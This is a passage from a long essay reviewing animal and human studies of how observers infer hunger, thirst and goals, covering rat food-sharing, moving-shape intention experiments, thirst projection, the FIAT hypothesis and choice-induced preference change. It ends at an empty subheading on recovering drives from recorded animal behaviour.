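In 2020, Karin Schneeberger and colleagues reported that rats give more food to hungry partners, using odour as the cue. Their study was one of a series by Michael Taborsky's group. According to Schino and colleagues' summary, the series found that rats also respond to particular calls and to a partner's failed attempts to reach food.

This is what behaviour reading predicts, if "behaviour" includes anything an animal can detect about another's body. A rat may tend to give food when it meets a certain smell, and the smell may be a reliable sign of hunger, without the rat representing hunger at all. The variety of cues does not show that the rat represents hunger either. Connecting three cues directly to giving food takes three links, while connecting them through an idea of hunger takes four, so Miller's argument from economy does not support the more complicated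 account. It would begin to if the smell changed several things the rat did. A rat that understood its partner was hungry might give it more food, guard its own food more closely, and follow the partner in the expectation of being led to a meal.

A different observer could draw a real inference from the same smell. A physiologist who knew which chemicals a fasting rat gives off could conclude from them that a rat was hungry and predict that it would work for food, choose food over water and put up with a bad taste. The smell is as free of culture and biography for him as for the rat, but he can do more with it.

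Species also respond to the same cue in different ways. Schino and colleagues found that capuchins shared no more when a partner tried and failed to reach the food. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues review experiments on helping in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016). In these experiments, jackdaws were more generous to a bird that approached the food, but marmosets were less willing to pull food towards a partner that reached for it. Reaching is good evidence that a partner wants food, so an animal that fails to help may have understood this and not cared.

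### Heyes's criticism

In *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that every recent result could come from animals attending to things they can observe. Most of her examples are about what chimpanzees know of what others can see, but the argument also applies to jays. A male could know that a female who has eaten larvae takes fewer of them, and act on that, without knowing why.

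Whiten had proposed a way round this. If an animal represents a hidden state, a new sign of that state should produce the same responses as the familiar signs. Heyes replies that ordinary learning can also produce the same responses. The new sign may look like a familiar one, or the two may have occurred together in the past, so that either now brings the other to mind. Experimenters have demonstrated the second effect in rats.

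Heyes's reply also applies to the test that Ostojić, Cheke and colleagues most want to run. They accept that their experiments have not ruled out that the female shows her waning desire during the meal, or that the male follows a rule triggered by the sight of her eating. They propose to let him discover what she has eaten without seeing her eat it. For example, he might see her go behind a screen with a dish of wax moth larvae, then see the empty dish after she comes out. If he then gives her mealworms, he can't be responding to the sight of her eating. But he has seen full dishes, eating birds and empty dishes together all his life, and on Heyes's account the empty dish might bring the eating to mind and trigger the same rule.

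Heyes also criticises people who dismiss such results as "behaviour reading". She argues that researchers can invent a behavioural rule to fit any result, and that most of the rules in the literature come from common sense and have no evidence behind them. Halina similarly objects that sceptics produce alternatives too easily. Heyes wants critics to name a learning process that psychologists have studied independently, and to work out what it predicts. By her standard, the rule "give her what you haven't seen her eat" is not yet a serious rival to desire-state attribution, because nobody has shown how a jay would come to have it.

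She finds Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind more promising. On this theory, an animal can track where others last encountered an object. That would help explain why a jay hides food out of a watcher's view. It is less helpful for explaining how a male feeds his mate, because the theory has a substitute for belief but none for an appetite that changes with eating.

Ostojić, Cheke and colleagues suggest another test, varying how much the female eats. A male who follows the simple rule should respond the same way whether she eats one larva or twenty, while a male who understands satiety should respond differently. Learning could still explain a graded response if he had often seen her eat different amounts. Heyes recommends an approach that would avoid this problem. An animal wears two kinds of goggles, learns that only one kind blocks its view, and then has to predict what another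 animal wearing them will do. A similar test for hunger would use a new food that is unexpectedly filling. A male would eat it alone and find that he no longer wanted larvae, then watch his mate eat it for the first time. If he offered her fewer larvae afterwards, he could not have learned to do so from her past behaviour.

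## Experiments with adults on moving shapes and on projected thirst

Adults know so much about other people that it is hard to tell which part of their knowledge they use when they infer a purpose. To find out, some psychologists have shown people moving shapes on a screen, which removes almost everything except movement. Others have made people thirsty or cold and then asked them what somebody else was feeling.

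### Six purposes on an empty screen

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple moving geometric shapes. Viewers readily saw purposes in the movements, such as one triangle trying to catch another. The accuracy of these interpretations couldn't be tested, because the shapes had no goals.

Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, designed a test with correct answers. They reasoned that moving uses energy, so an animal should move only when it can gain something that matters for survival or reproduction, or avoid harm. From this they derived six kinds of interaction between two individuals. Chasing and fighting matter for survival, and courting for reproduction. Following and guarding matter for both, as when young animals follow a parent to shelter or one animal keeps another off a patch of food. Playing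 is practice for the other five.

They then asked pairs of people in Berlin to act these out. Each player sat alone at a computer and used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The program gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed, so they moved more like bodies than cursors. The researchers told the players only which interaction to produce and asked them to make it easy for an onlooker to recognise. A third person watched from another room and chose one of the six labels. For each correct choice, all three earned a Deutschmark. Ten groups made 240 recordings, and the researchers kept the 24 that judges had identified most accurately, four of each kind.

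Twelve other German adults watched 40 seconds of each recording and chose among the same six labels. They were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

| What the players were acting out | Correct answers out of 48 | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 42 | Playing (3) |
| Courting | 41 | Playing (4) |
| Following | 38 | Chasing (7) |
| Fighting | 33 | Playing (6) |
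| Playing | 31 | Chasing and fighting (6 each) |
| Guarding | 30 | Playing (12) |

Viewers never confused chasing with courting, although in both one arrowhead keeps approaching the other. They mistook guarding for playing a quarter of the time. Barrett and colleagues point out that play borrows movements from other activities, which would make them easy to confuse. The empty screen may also have contributed, because viewers in Berlin saw one arrowhead rush at another for no visible reason. Someone who sees a dog repeatedly drive another dog away from a bone can see what it is guarding. An observer inferring goals from basic drives may use the physical surroundings, which this experiment removed along with culture and biography.

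The movements differed in simple ways. In both chasing and following, two individuals head in roughly the same direction, but the chasers moved more than five times as fast as the followers. A courting player moved more than twice as fast as the player being courted. In earlier work, the researchers had found that several mechanical procedures, including a rule based on very few cues, could use such measurements to sort the interactions about as accurately as adults do. So a viewer could have done well by matching patterns of movement to labels, which is a form of behaviour reading. Barrett and colleagues did not establish which cues or procedures people use.

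The 75 per cent figure also applies only to unusually clear examples, because the researchers discarded nine tenths of the recordings and paid the players to be recognisable. In their earlier experiments, they gave players more explicit instructions but did not pay anyone for accuracy, and viewers were right only 49 per cent of the time. Real animals often have no interest in being understood, and a predator may have good reason to hide what it is doing. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, participants had to pick out a chaser among other moving objects. They did best when the chaser headed directly for its target and worst when a person controlled it.

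### The same clips in Ecuador

The players and viewers all lived in Berlin, so they might have relied on shared conventions. Barrett and colleagues mention that these participants grew up with the same evening cartoons and learned to drive the same way on the Autobahn. To test this, Barrett took a laptop to a village of the Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in the Amazon basin of Ecuador. The 23 adults who took part had seen televisions and computers on visits to the city, but had almost never used a computer. Many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen.

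The Shuar had an easier task than the first group of Germans. They saw 20-second clips of chasing, fighting, following and playing, and for each clip they chose between a correct label and an incorrect one. They were right 79 per cent of the time, and forty German adults who did the same task were right 80 per cent. The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when it was wrong.

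These scores look slightly better than the 75 per cent from the first experiment, but guessing between two labels succeeds half the time. Suppose that a viewer recognises a proportion p of the clips and guesses at random on the rest. With k labels to choose from, the proportion of correct answers will be

p + (1 − p)/k

A score of 75 per cent with six labels then implies that p is 0.7, while a score of 80 per cent with two labels implies that p is 0.6. This correction is rough because people can also rule out a label without being sure of the right one.

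The two groups can still be compared, even though the clips were selected for clarity. German judges picked the clips, which should have favoured German viewers, yet the Shuar did about as well. The groups were too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but if the skill depended on growing up in Germany, the difference should have been much larger.

The supplied labels are a more serious limitation. Viewers learned from them that the dots had a purpose and that it was one of two, which someone watching two strangers run across a field would not know. The labels can also make the test harder. When the researchers gave the same test to 36 German children, four- and five-year-olds did better than chance and three-year-olds did not, but children of every age did worst on chasing, which they identified only 40 per cent of the time overall. The researchers suspect that many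 children didn't know the German word used for it, *verfolgen*, since some asked what it meant. The German adults also did worst on chasing, so the word may not be the whole explanation.

The test in Ecuador did not include courting or guarding, so we don't know whether the Shuar would recognise a German courtship. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* gives some reason to doubt that they would. In that study, people in a remote Kreung village in Cambodia watched Western point-light displays, in which moving dots mark the parts of a person's body. They recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than chance, but not love. Americans also matched videos of Kreung people acting out five emotions to the right labels more often than chance.

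The researchers suggest that recognising love may depend partly on cultural cues, or on something other than bodily movement, such as touch or a facial expression. It seems unlikely that the displays themselves confused the Kreung, because they recognised the other five emotions. Pica, Jackson and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, showed dots representing a walking person, cat or pigeon to Mundurucu people in the Brazilian Amazon. Although the participants had not seen such displays before, they could tell which way the figure was facing 98 per cent of the time. This did not require them to infer why the figure was walking.

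In one of the studies, the Kreung described the displays in their own words, which helps with the problem of supplied labels. But an observer can recognize an emotion without knowing exactly what the person's goal is. Someone who sees that a woman is afraid can infer that she wants to get away from something, but still has to find out what. Societies also differ in how much a person's intention matters when people judge him, even when they agree about what he was trying to do.

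None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise a bodily need. A viewer who correctly answers "chasing" knows that one dot is trying to catch the other, but not whether it is hungry, angry or defending its territory. Viewers in the Berlin experiment identified the players' immediate goals, but they could not have discovered from the movement that the players were trying to earn a Deutschmark.

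### Thirsty people and lost hikers

If people judge others partly by consulting themselves, changing how they feel should change what they think others feel. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this that Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein published in 2003. They approached people arriving at a university gym for at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise and offered them a bottle of water for completing a short survey. They randomly assigned people to answer it before or after exercising. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water, and asked whether hunger or thirst would bother them more.

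Of the people who had not yet exercised, 57 per cent said thirst, compared with 88 per cent of those who had just finished. In the first group, 52 per cent said the hikers would regret leaving behind water more than leaving behind food, compared with 82 per cent in the second. When asked about themselves, 61 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second thought that thirst would bother them more than hunger if they were lost.

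Van Boven and colleagues explain this by proposing that people first imagine how they would feel in the other person's situation, then adjust for any differences they see between themselves and that person. If this is right, exercise should affect what people say about the hikers only by affecting what they say about themselves. The correlations fit this prediction. Once the researchers accounted for people's predictions about themselves, current thirst did not help to explain what they said about the hikers. People also report thinking this way. In an earlier study with a different story about stranded hikers, 79 per cent of participants mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' place.

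This projection resembles the mistake of the thirsty preschoolers who chose water for the next day, but the adults who had exercised may not have been wrong. The hikers had neither food nor water, and people can go much longer without food. The adults who had not exercised may instead have underestimated the hikers' thirst. The experiment shows that a person's own state changes the inference, but not whether it makes the inference worse.

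In another study, Van Boven, Loewenstein and David Dunning could check people's predictions against what others did. They offered some people five dollars to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of an audience, and asked others only to imagine the offer. Those who imagined it predicted that 36 per cent of people facing the real choice would dance. Those who faced the real choice predicted 31 per cent, but only 8 per cent of them agreed to dance. Embarrassment is not a bodily need like thirst, but the result suggests that people can have a feeling and still misjudge how it will affect someone else.

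### Where projection stops

Exercise might have influenced the gym users' answers simply by reminding them that exertion makes people thirsty. In *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012), Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth describe two experiments that make this less likely. They told participants about a politically active hiker who gets lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. For some participants the hiker was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights, and for others a right-wing Republican who opposed them. Participants said which of hunger, thirst or cold would be most unpleasant for the hiker, and whether their politics were similar to the hiker's.

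The first experiment took place in Michigan in January, when the temperature averaged about −14 °C. O'Brien and Ellsworth questioned 60 students at an outdoor bus stop and 60 inside a nearby library. In the second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, and the researchers gave water to only about half of them. The table shows how many participants named cold in the first experiment and thirst in the second.

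| State of the participant | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with different politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty after snacks | 71% | 37% |
| Snacks with water | 20% | 26% |

Being cold or thirsty strongly affected how participants judged a hiker who shared their politics, but had little or no effect on how they judged one who did not. If the snacks had merely reminded people of thirst, they should have affected judgements of both hikers. Students at a bus stop may differ from students in a library in more than how cold they are, but in the second experiment the researchers chose at random who received water.

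O'Brien and Ellsworth's data don't quite establish their conclusion that the effect disappears when people judge someone unlike themselves. Thirsty participants chose thirst for the dissimilar hiker somewhat more often than the others did (37 per cent against 26), and with 141 people divided among four groups, the study could have missed a modest effect. The research summary in *More Than Skin Deep*, the article in which they first published the work, also says that cold participants overestimated how much cold bothered others. But the hiker was fictional, so there was no correct answer to compare their estimates with.

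Participants apparently treated political disagreement as relevant to how cold or thirsty a person would be. O'Brien and Ellsworth point out that no obvious stereotype explains this, as a belief that Democrats need less water than Republicans would. Perhaps people stop imagining themselves in someone's place when they dislike or feel distant from that person. If so, they would be using cultural information to decide whether to make an inference that doesn't require it.

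In a small follow-up, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked Michigan students what share of a university's budget should go towards food. Students who had not yet had lunch wanted their own university to spend 19 per cent, while those who had eaten wanted 11 per cent. Both groups said about 11 per cent for Ohio State, a rival. They may have recognised that Ohio State's students get hungry but been unwilling to help a rival.

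*Projection of Visceral Needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) reports two studies meant to replicate and extend the earlier research. People projected more when the researchers made them very thirsty and did not satisfy that thirst. In the second study, projection increased when people were thirsty and felt broadly similar to the person they were judging, but again only if their thirst was not satisfied. These results support both main findings, although the second study concerned a general sense of similarity rather than political agreement. They also suggest that the effect comes from being thirsty at the time, since it did not persist after people's thirst was satisfied.

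People also project goals that don't come from a bodily need. *Goal projection in public places* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2015) found that commuters who were determined to catch a particular train tended to think other commuters wanted to catch it too, provided those commuters seemed similar to them. Projection should be more reliable for thirst than for trains, because everyone who goes without water gets thirsty, while other people on the platform may be going somewhere else.

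### Whether one must have felt a drive to recognise it

Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that we can form an idea of what others feel only by imagining what we would feel in their situation. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave this idea an evolutionary purpose in *Nature's Psychologists* (1980), where he connected consciousness with the need to understand other members of one's species. He wrote in New Scientist (1982) that consciousness gives him a model for explaining his own behaviour that he could not have devised in any other way. One of the terms in that model is "hunger", which he said corresponds to a state of his brain.

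Humphrey argues that human beings are built alike, so their motives are probably alike, and a person who understands his own hunger can use it to explain why someone else is looking for food. A reviewer in The Spectator (1983) quotes him as saying that without introspection, deciphering other people's behaviour would be "quite beyond my powers". In Miller's terms, introspection gives a person the intervening variable directly. He does not have to notice that skipped meals, exercise and cold weather all lead to several kinds of food-seeking, because he feels a single hunger that connects them.

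Taken strictly, Humphrey's argument implies that someone who had never felt a drive could not recognise it in others. The research on moving shapes gives little support to that. A mechanical rule, which has no drives, can tell chasing from courting by speed and direction. Humphrey could reply that the rule sorts movements without understanding what the chaser wants. That is fair, but the viewers in Berlin and Ecuador only had to choose a label, so their success doesn't show that they drew on their own experience either.

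The research on projection supports a weaker claim, that people often consult themselves. They seem to do so even when they can't have had the relevant experience. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either Tom, who had survived testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son had nearly died during birth. Asked to rate how far they had put themselves in that person's place, on a scale from −3 to 3, women averaged 1.27 for Tom and men averaged 0.98 for Sheila. About half of the participants thought of an experience of their own that seemed similar, such as a serious flu or a boyfriend who cheated.

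The researchers did not measure whether these students understood Tom or Sheila correctly. Still, the results suggest that a person can piece together an unfamiliar state from familiar ones, which makes the strict claim hard to test. A physiologist who has never been severely short of salt has still been thirsty and craved particular foods. If he recognised a salt craving in a rat, as the research on adrenal glands shows he could, we would not know whether he had used his memories of thirst or only his knowledge of hormones.

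O'Brien and Ellsworth's results show that people can estimate another person's need without projecting what they feel at the moment. On a scale from 0 to 10, thirsty participants rated the thirst of a hiker with different politics at 5.7. Participants who had drunk water rated both that hiker and a hiker with similar politics at 5.4. The thirsty participants therefore judged their political opponent to be about as thirsty as the other participants judged either hiker, either by remembering what it is like to be thirsty or by knowing that people without water need it.

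Only an observer who had never felt thirst or anything like it could distinguish between those two explanations. If he could learn by watching people which circumstances make them seek water, and then predict what they would do after eating something salty for the first time, the strict claim would be false. Humphrey's argument also assumes that people know which drives they have. Byrnes's grumpy children, who did not realise they were hungry until the first bite, would have had trouble using their own hunger to recognise anyone else's.

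## Inferring goals from one's own behaviour

Humphrey thought that people understand others by consulting themselves. But a person may also learn what he wants much as a stranger would, by looking at what he has done. In 2022, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) proposed that people adopt the goals they read into their own past behaviour. He called this the "FIAT hypothesis", short for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos". *Telos* is Greek for an end or purpose.

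### From eating to storing food

The hypothesis offers an answer to a puzzle about evolution. Genes can make a baby hungry when it lacks nutrients, but they can't directly give it a concept such as saving food. They could, however, give it drives along with a tendency to interpret the behaviour those drives cause. With hunger, the process might go like this:

1. A girl gets hungry, looks for food, eats, and loses interest in food once she is full.
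2. After many meals she notices the pattern and asks, in effect, what someone who behaved like this would be trying to achieve. One answer is that such a person wants to have enough food.
3. She adopts that goal. It gives her a reason to put apples in the cellar after a large meal, when hunger gives her none.
4. Storing apples is now part of her past behaviour too, so she can interpret it in turn. She may conclude that she is someone who provides for the future, and start saving money.

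In the third step, the girl goes further in the direction of the drive than the drive alone would take her, as people do under the hypothesis. She also has to know that she will be hungry again. The preschoolers in Moses's study had trouble telling which of two people would want to eat, so they might not manage this step.

Natural selection can also produce food storing without such inference. Jays hide food, presumably without reflecting on their past meals. So the hypothesis is more useful for explaining why a person who stores apples might also buy a freezer, since no instinct could have prepared her to do that.

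People may also adopt goals they attribute to others. tsvibt borrows an example from Jordan Peterson's *Maps of Meaning*, in which a toddler reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother grabs her hand. The girl learns that her mother cares more about the sculpture than about letting her explore. On the FIAT hypothesis, she might come to value the sculpture herself.

### Why one goal and not another

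Eating when hungry fits many goals besides having enough food. The girl might conclude that she wants to avoid feeling hungry, in which case a pill that suppressed her appetite would serve her goal as well as a full cellar. If her family always eats together, she might conclude that she wants company. tsvibt concedes he has left the choice among interpretations "quite unspecified", and quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". Researchers who use computers to estimate goals from behaviour have the same problem, and can prove that many goals fit the same actions.

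His example of snakes shows how serious the gap is. Infants take a special interest in snakes and spiders without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they are afraid of snakes. Children might notice how closely they watch snakes, conclude that snakes must be important to them, and guess that this is because snakes are dangerous. But they could as easily guess that snakes are good to eat. Infants also pay special attention to faces, and few people grow up thinking of faces as threats. tsvibt also asks what the hypothesis would fail to explain. It would predict neither a fear of snakes nor a taste for them if it could explain both equally well.

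The girl could settle some of these questions from her drives. She knows what she felt as well as what she did, and she has thousands of meals to compare. If she eats just as eagerly alone, she can rule out company as her main reason. But most children have never eaten a snake or been bitten by one, so they can't use hunger or pain to work out why they stare at snakes. A child whose mother snatches her away from a snake gets a different answer from one whose family cooks snakes. The hypothesis allows for both, since children can adopt their parents' goals, but then what a child ends up wanting depends on where she was born.

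Drives may be better evidence of a goal when several of them favour the same outcome. People avoid pain, injury, illness and getting lost, and tsvibt suggests that death is like an extreme version of each. Someone who noticed that she avoids all of these could conclude that she wants to stay alive. The reasoning resembles Miller's argument for thirst, with a single goal connecting many circumstances to many actions. But she could also conclude that she only wants to avoid feeling bad, and a person who adopted that goal would have no objection to a painless death.

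### Imitation, prediction and principles

A simpler explanation for why the girl stores apples is that she copies her parents, who fill the cellar every autumn. tsvibt agrees that people sometimes copy behaviour without adopting its purpose. What they do next should show which happened. A girl who only copied would store apples, while one who had adopted the goal might find a way to preserve pears that nobody had shown her. But he also allows that people may first copy and then interpret their own copying, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. One reader wondered whether the human habit of copying too much has the same source.

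Another reader commented on tsvibt's essay that the book *On Intelligence* contains a similar idea. In the book's account, the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns to predict what the body will do, beginning with its reflexes, and much of the time the person does what the cortex predicts. A brain that only predicted would keep repeating what it did in infancy, so other parts of the brain have to react to the predictions and sometimes override them. The girl would then store food because she expects herself to, without needing to work out a purpose.

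The same reader looked for a case that could refute the FIAT hypothesis, in which someone pursues a goal that he could not have inferred from his past. The reader considered a first courtship, which is complicated and has an aim, and for which the suitor has no earlier courtships to interpret. But he has seen other people court, so he could be imitating them. Someone defending the hypothesis replied that the suitor might have noticed himself seeking one person's company and inferred his goal from that, but conceded that this was a poor explanation, since by the same reasoning people would fall in love with anyone they had done a favour for. A better test would be someone who did something that surprised even himself and that nobody around him was doing. The reader's suggestions included Christopher Knight, who went to live in the woods.

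A third reader objected that goals are the wrong unit. Suppose a woman sees that "you do this to me" is like "I do this to you". She can then move from "you shouldn't hit me" to "I shouldn't hit you". Later, perhaps while explaining to her child why hitting is wrong, she notices that she reasons this way and turns it into a principle. The principle gains support because it makes sense of her other beliefs, such as that stealing is wrong, and she may refine it until it resembles Kant's. People treat scientific hypotheses in a similar way, and it would be contrived to describe each step as adopting a goal.

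This objection also suggests an answer to Eisenstat. If inferring one's own goals is a special case of making sense of things, people will choose the interpretation that best fits everything else they believe. For most adults, those beliefs include many they learned from their culture.

### Bem and the shampoo

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a related idea, self-perception theory, in 1967. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) illustrates this reasoning with a shopper choosing a shampoo. She isn't sure whether she likes a certain brand, but she remembers buying it before. She decides that she must have had a good reason, infers that she likes it, and buys it again. A stranger who had seen her buy it could have made the same inference. If she has forgotten that she was in a rush or that the shampoo was on special offer, the inference will be wrong.

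Bem's shopper thinks she has discovered what she already liked, while on the FIAT hypothesis she would be acquiring a goal. The two are difficult to distinguish by experiment because she buys the shampoo again in both cases. Psychologists can test whether behaviour changes preferences at all, though some of the evidence is mixed. People who have agreed to put a small sign in their front yard are much more likely to accept a big ugly one with a similar message. But tsvibt notes that a good deed sometimes has the opposite effect, because people then feel entitled to do something less good.

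The main rival to Bem's theory is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Festinger held that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour and attitudes conflict, and often change the attitude to relieve the discomfort. Bem's theory explains the change as an inference people make from their own behaviour, which doesn't require discomfort.

In a standard experiment, called induced compliance, researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who were against an alcohol ban on campus to argue for one. They reminded some students that they could refuse, and simply told others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who felt free would change their minds more. Bem's theory predicts this too, because a student who is following instructions already has an explanation for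 what he wrote. The results matched this prediction, but each group had only ten students, and the difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for social psychology.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in modified form with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Participants who felt free to refuse did not differ significantly in attitude from those told to write. However, people who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral.

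This result fits neither theory well, since both predict that the freedom to refuse matters. The writers may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which would require no inference from behaviour. They could also have inferred their attitudes from what they wrote, overlooking the instructions as an obvious explanation for it, which would be a cruder form of self-perception than the one Bem proposed.

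### Ranking, choosing and ranking again

Jack Brehm introduced another standard experiment in 1956. Participants rank a set of objects, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen object usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. For fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that people's second rankings would shift towards what they chose even if their preferences never changed. Suppose a woman ranks a Chagall print seventh out of fifteen and a Kandinsky ninth. Rankings are never perfectly accurate, so she may really like the Kandinsky as much or more. Choosing the Kandinsky would be evidence that she does, so we should expect her to rank it higher the second time. If she chooses the Chagall instead, we should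 expect the gap between the two prints to widen. Either way, her choice helps predict the second ranking without causing it.

They tested this on students in Chicago by having half of them make the choice only after the second ranking, when it could no longer affect the rankings. The table shows how many places the two prints moved apart on average, adding the rise of the chosen print to the fall of the other.

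| Experiment | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In the first experiment, the small difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. In the second, where students knew they would receive the print they chose, the difference was a full place and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). So about half the movement in the second experiment, and most of it in the first, had nothing to do with choosing, though the rest may be a real effect of it.

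Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their objection. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the proof is incorrect, although part of it can be saved. The error doesn't affect their experiments, in which people's evaluations of the prints moved apart before anyone had chosen between them. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still using Brehm's original design without answering the criticism. Others corrected the design, and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, conclude from a meta-analysis of the corrected studies that choosing does change preferences.

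PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations higher after choosing them, and still did so three years later. Their ratings did not change this way when a computer had told them which to choose. That contrast does not by itself correct for the problem Chen and Risen raised, because a computer's choice is not evidence of what a person likes.

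### Swapped choices and easy lotteries

In choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter misleads people about what they chose. For example, a participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter uses a card trick to present the rejected face as her choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic report that studies using such deceptions typically find that people later rate the supposedly chosen option higher and the supposedly rejected one lower.

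When the swap works, Chen and Risen's objection can't explain such a change, because the participant's real choice was evidence that she preferred the other face. The change also suggests that what she believes she did can matter more than what she actually did. If so, both the behaviour and the goal in the FIAT hypothesis may be "fictitious". But the evidence is mostly ratings of things like faces and imaginary holidays, about which people may have no firm opinion, and changing a rating has no consequences for them.

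Alós-Ferrer and Granic therefore used real money and no deception. Each participant in their large online experiment first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was obviously better or worse, assigned at random. The experimenters could therefore predict whether a participant who wanted more money would take the target. The participant then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People chose the target almost equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it.

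This is good evidence that taking an option does not automatically make it more attractive, but weaker evidence against Bem, whose theory concerns people who are unsure what they want. Someone who rejects a lottery because the other one pays more knows why she rejected it and has no need to infer that she dislikes it. This objection applies less to *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, which also reports no change, in an experiment where participants compared items they had rated equally.

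### Monkeys, toddlers and infants

Adults may change their preferences to keep a consistent story about themselves. Monkeys have no such story, and infants can hardly have begun to form one, so a similar change in their preferences would need another explanation.

In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two items they seemed to like equally, A and B. They then offered a choice between the rejected item and a third, C. Children who had rejected B picked it over C only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for children who had been given A without choosing it.

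Chen and Risen objected that 50 per cent is the wrong baseline. If a child has even slight preferences among A, B and C, choosing A over B leaves three possible orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes before B in two of them, so a child whose preferences never changed would choose C over B about two times in three, close to what the experimenters found.

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, answered with an experiment in which children chose blindly. They showed 96 four-year-olds three toys that differed only in colour, then hid two in one stocking and the third in another. Half the children reached into the first stocking and chose a toy without looking. The other half had to take the toy the experimenter had moved to the top. All the children then chose between the toy left in the first stocking and the one in the second.

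Of the 48 children who had first chosen blindly, 32 (67 per cent) chose the toy in the second stocking, compared with 17 of the 48 (35 per cent) who had not made a first choice. The children couldn't see the colours when they first chose, so that choice can't have revealed a colour preference. But almost half of the gap between the groups comes from the children who had no first choice, who tended to want the toy the experimenter hadn't given them. Egan and colleagues suggest that these children resented having the decision made for them.

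Monkeys won't obey an instruction not to look, so the experimenters tricked them. A capuchin watched an experimenter appear to hide two Skittles of different colours in a box of wood shavings, but she left only one there. When the monkey found it, she pretended to take the other out of the box. The monkey then chose ten times between the colour it seemed to have passed over and a new one. Seven capuchins picked the new colour 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they had seen the experimenter hide only one sweet and so had no apparent choice.

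The monkey result is weak. The reported p-values, 0.055 for the comparison with chance and 0.03 for the difference between conditions, match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.11 and 0.065. An appetite for sweets explains why a capuchin takes a Skittle but not why it avoids a particular colour. If the effect is real, the monkey's earlier behaviour would have added a preference that the drive did not supply.

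That still falls well short of adopting a goal. Egan and colleagues note that the change may not require an elaborate self-concept, and some models explain it as a general adjustment that brings preferences into line with behaviour. A monkey could value a sweet less after leaving it behind without considering what that choice shows about itself. The girl with the apples has to do more, because she acts in new ways to reach an outcome that her hunger never drove her to seek.

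Preverbal infants may show the effect too. In seven experiments with 189 infants, Silver and colleagues (2020, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*) found that infants changed their preferences after a choice much as adults do. Neither an attraction to novelty nor their existing preferences explained the infants' behaviour. Infants that young have made few decisions and don't yet have a well-developed idea of themselves.

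In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) gave 200 children aged 16 to 36 months a blind choice between two toys. Children of 26 months and over then preferred the toy they had chosen to a neutral toy, and a neutral toy to the one they had discarded. The younger children's choices were evidence against any such change in preference. In an earlier report on the study, *Does cognitive dissonance depend on self-concept?*, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2021) calculated that the data were 12.5 times as probable if the effect develops between the ages of one and two as if it does not. They had expected the effect to appear along with the child's self-concept, but the data were five times as probable if the two were unrelated as if they were related.

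The task may partly explain the difference. A child who chooses blindly has to connect her choice with a toy she couldn't see at the time, and Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues speculate that increasingly abstract representations contribute to the change at two. But if the effect really begins at two, language could also play a part. A parent who says "You picked the red one, so you must like red" is teaching a child to infer her preferences from her behaviour. Capuchins aren't taught this way, so the monkey experiment would be the better evidence that the inference doesn't require language if it had included more than seven monkeys.

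## Recovering drives from recorded animal behaviour

A girl who concludes from her past meals that she wants enough food can remember being hungry before them. A researcher who studies a mouse has only a record of where it went and what it did there. Several groups now use computers to estimate from such records what an animal wanted. Their method is easier to follow after seeing the reverse calculation, which starts with an animal's needs and works out what it should find rewarding.

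### From needs to rewards

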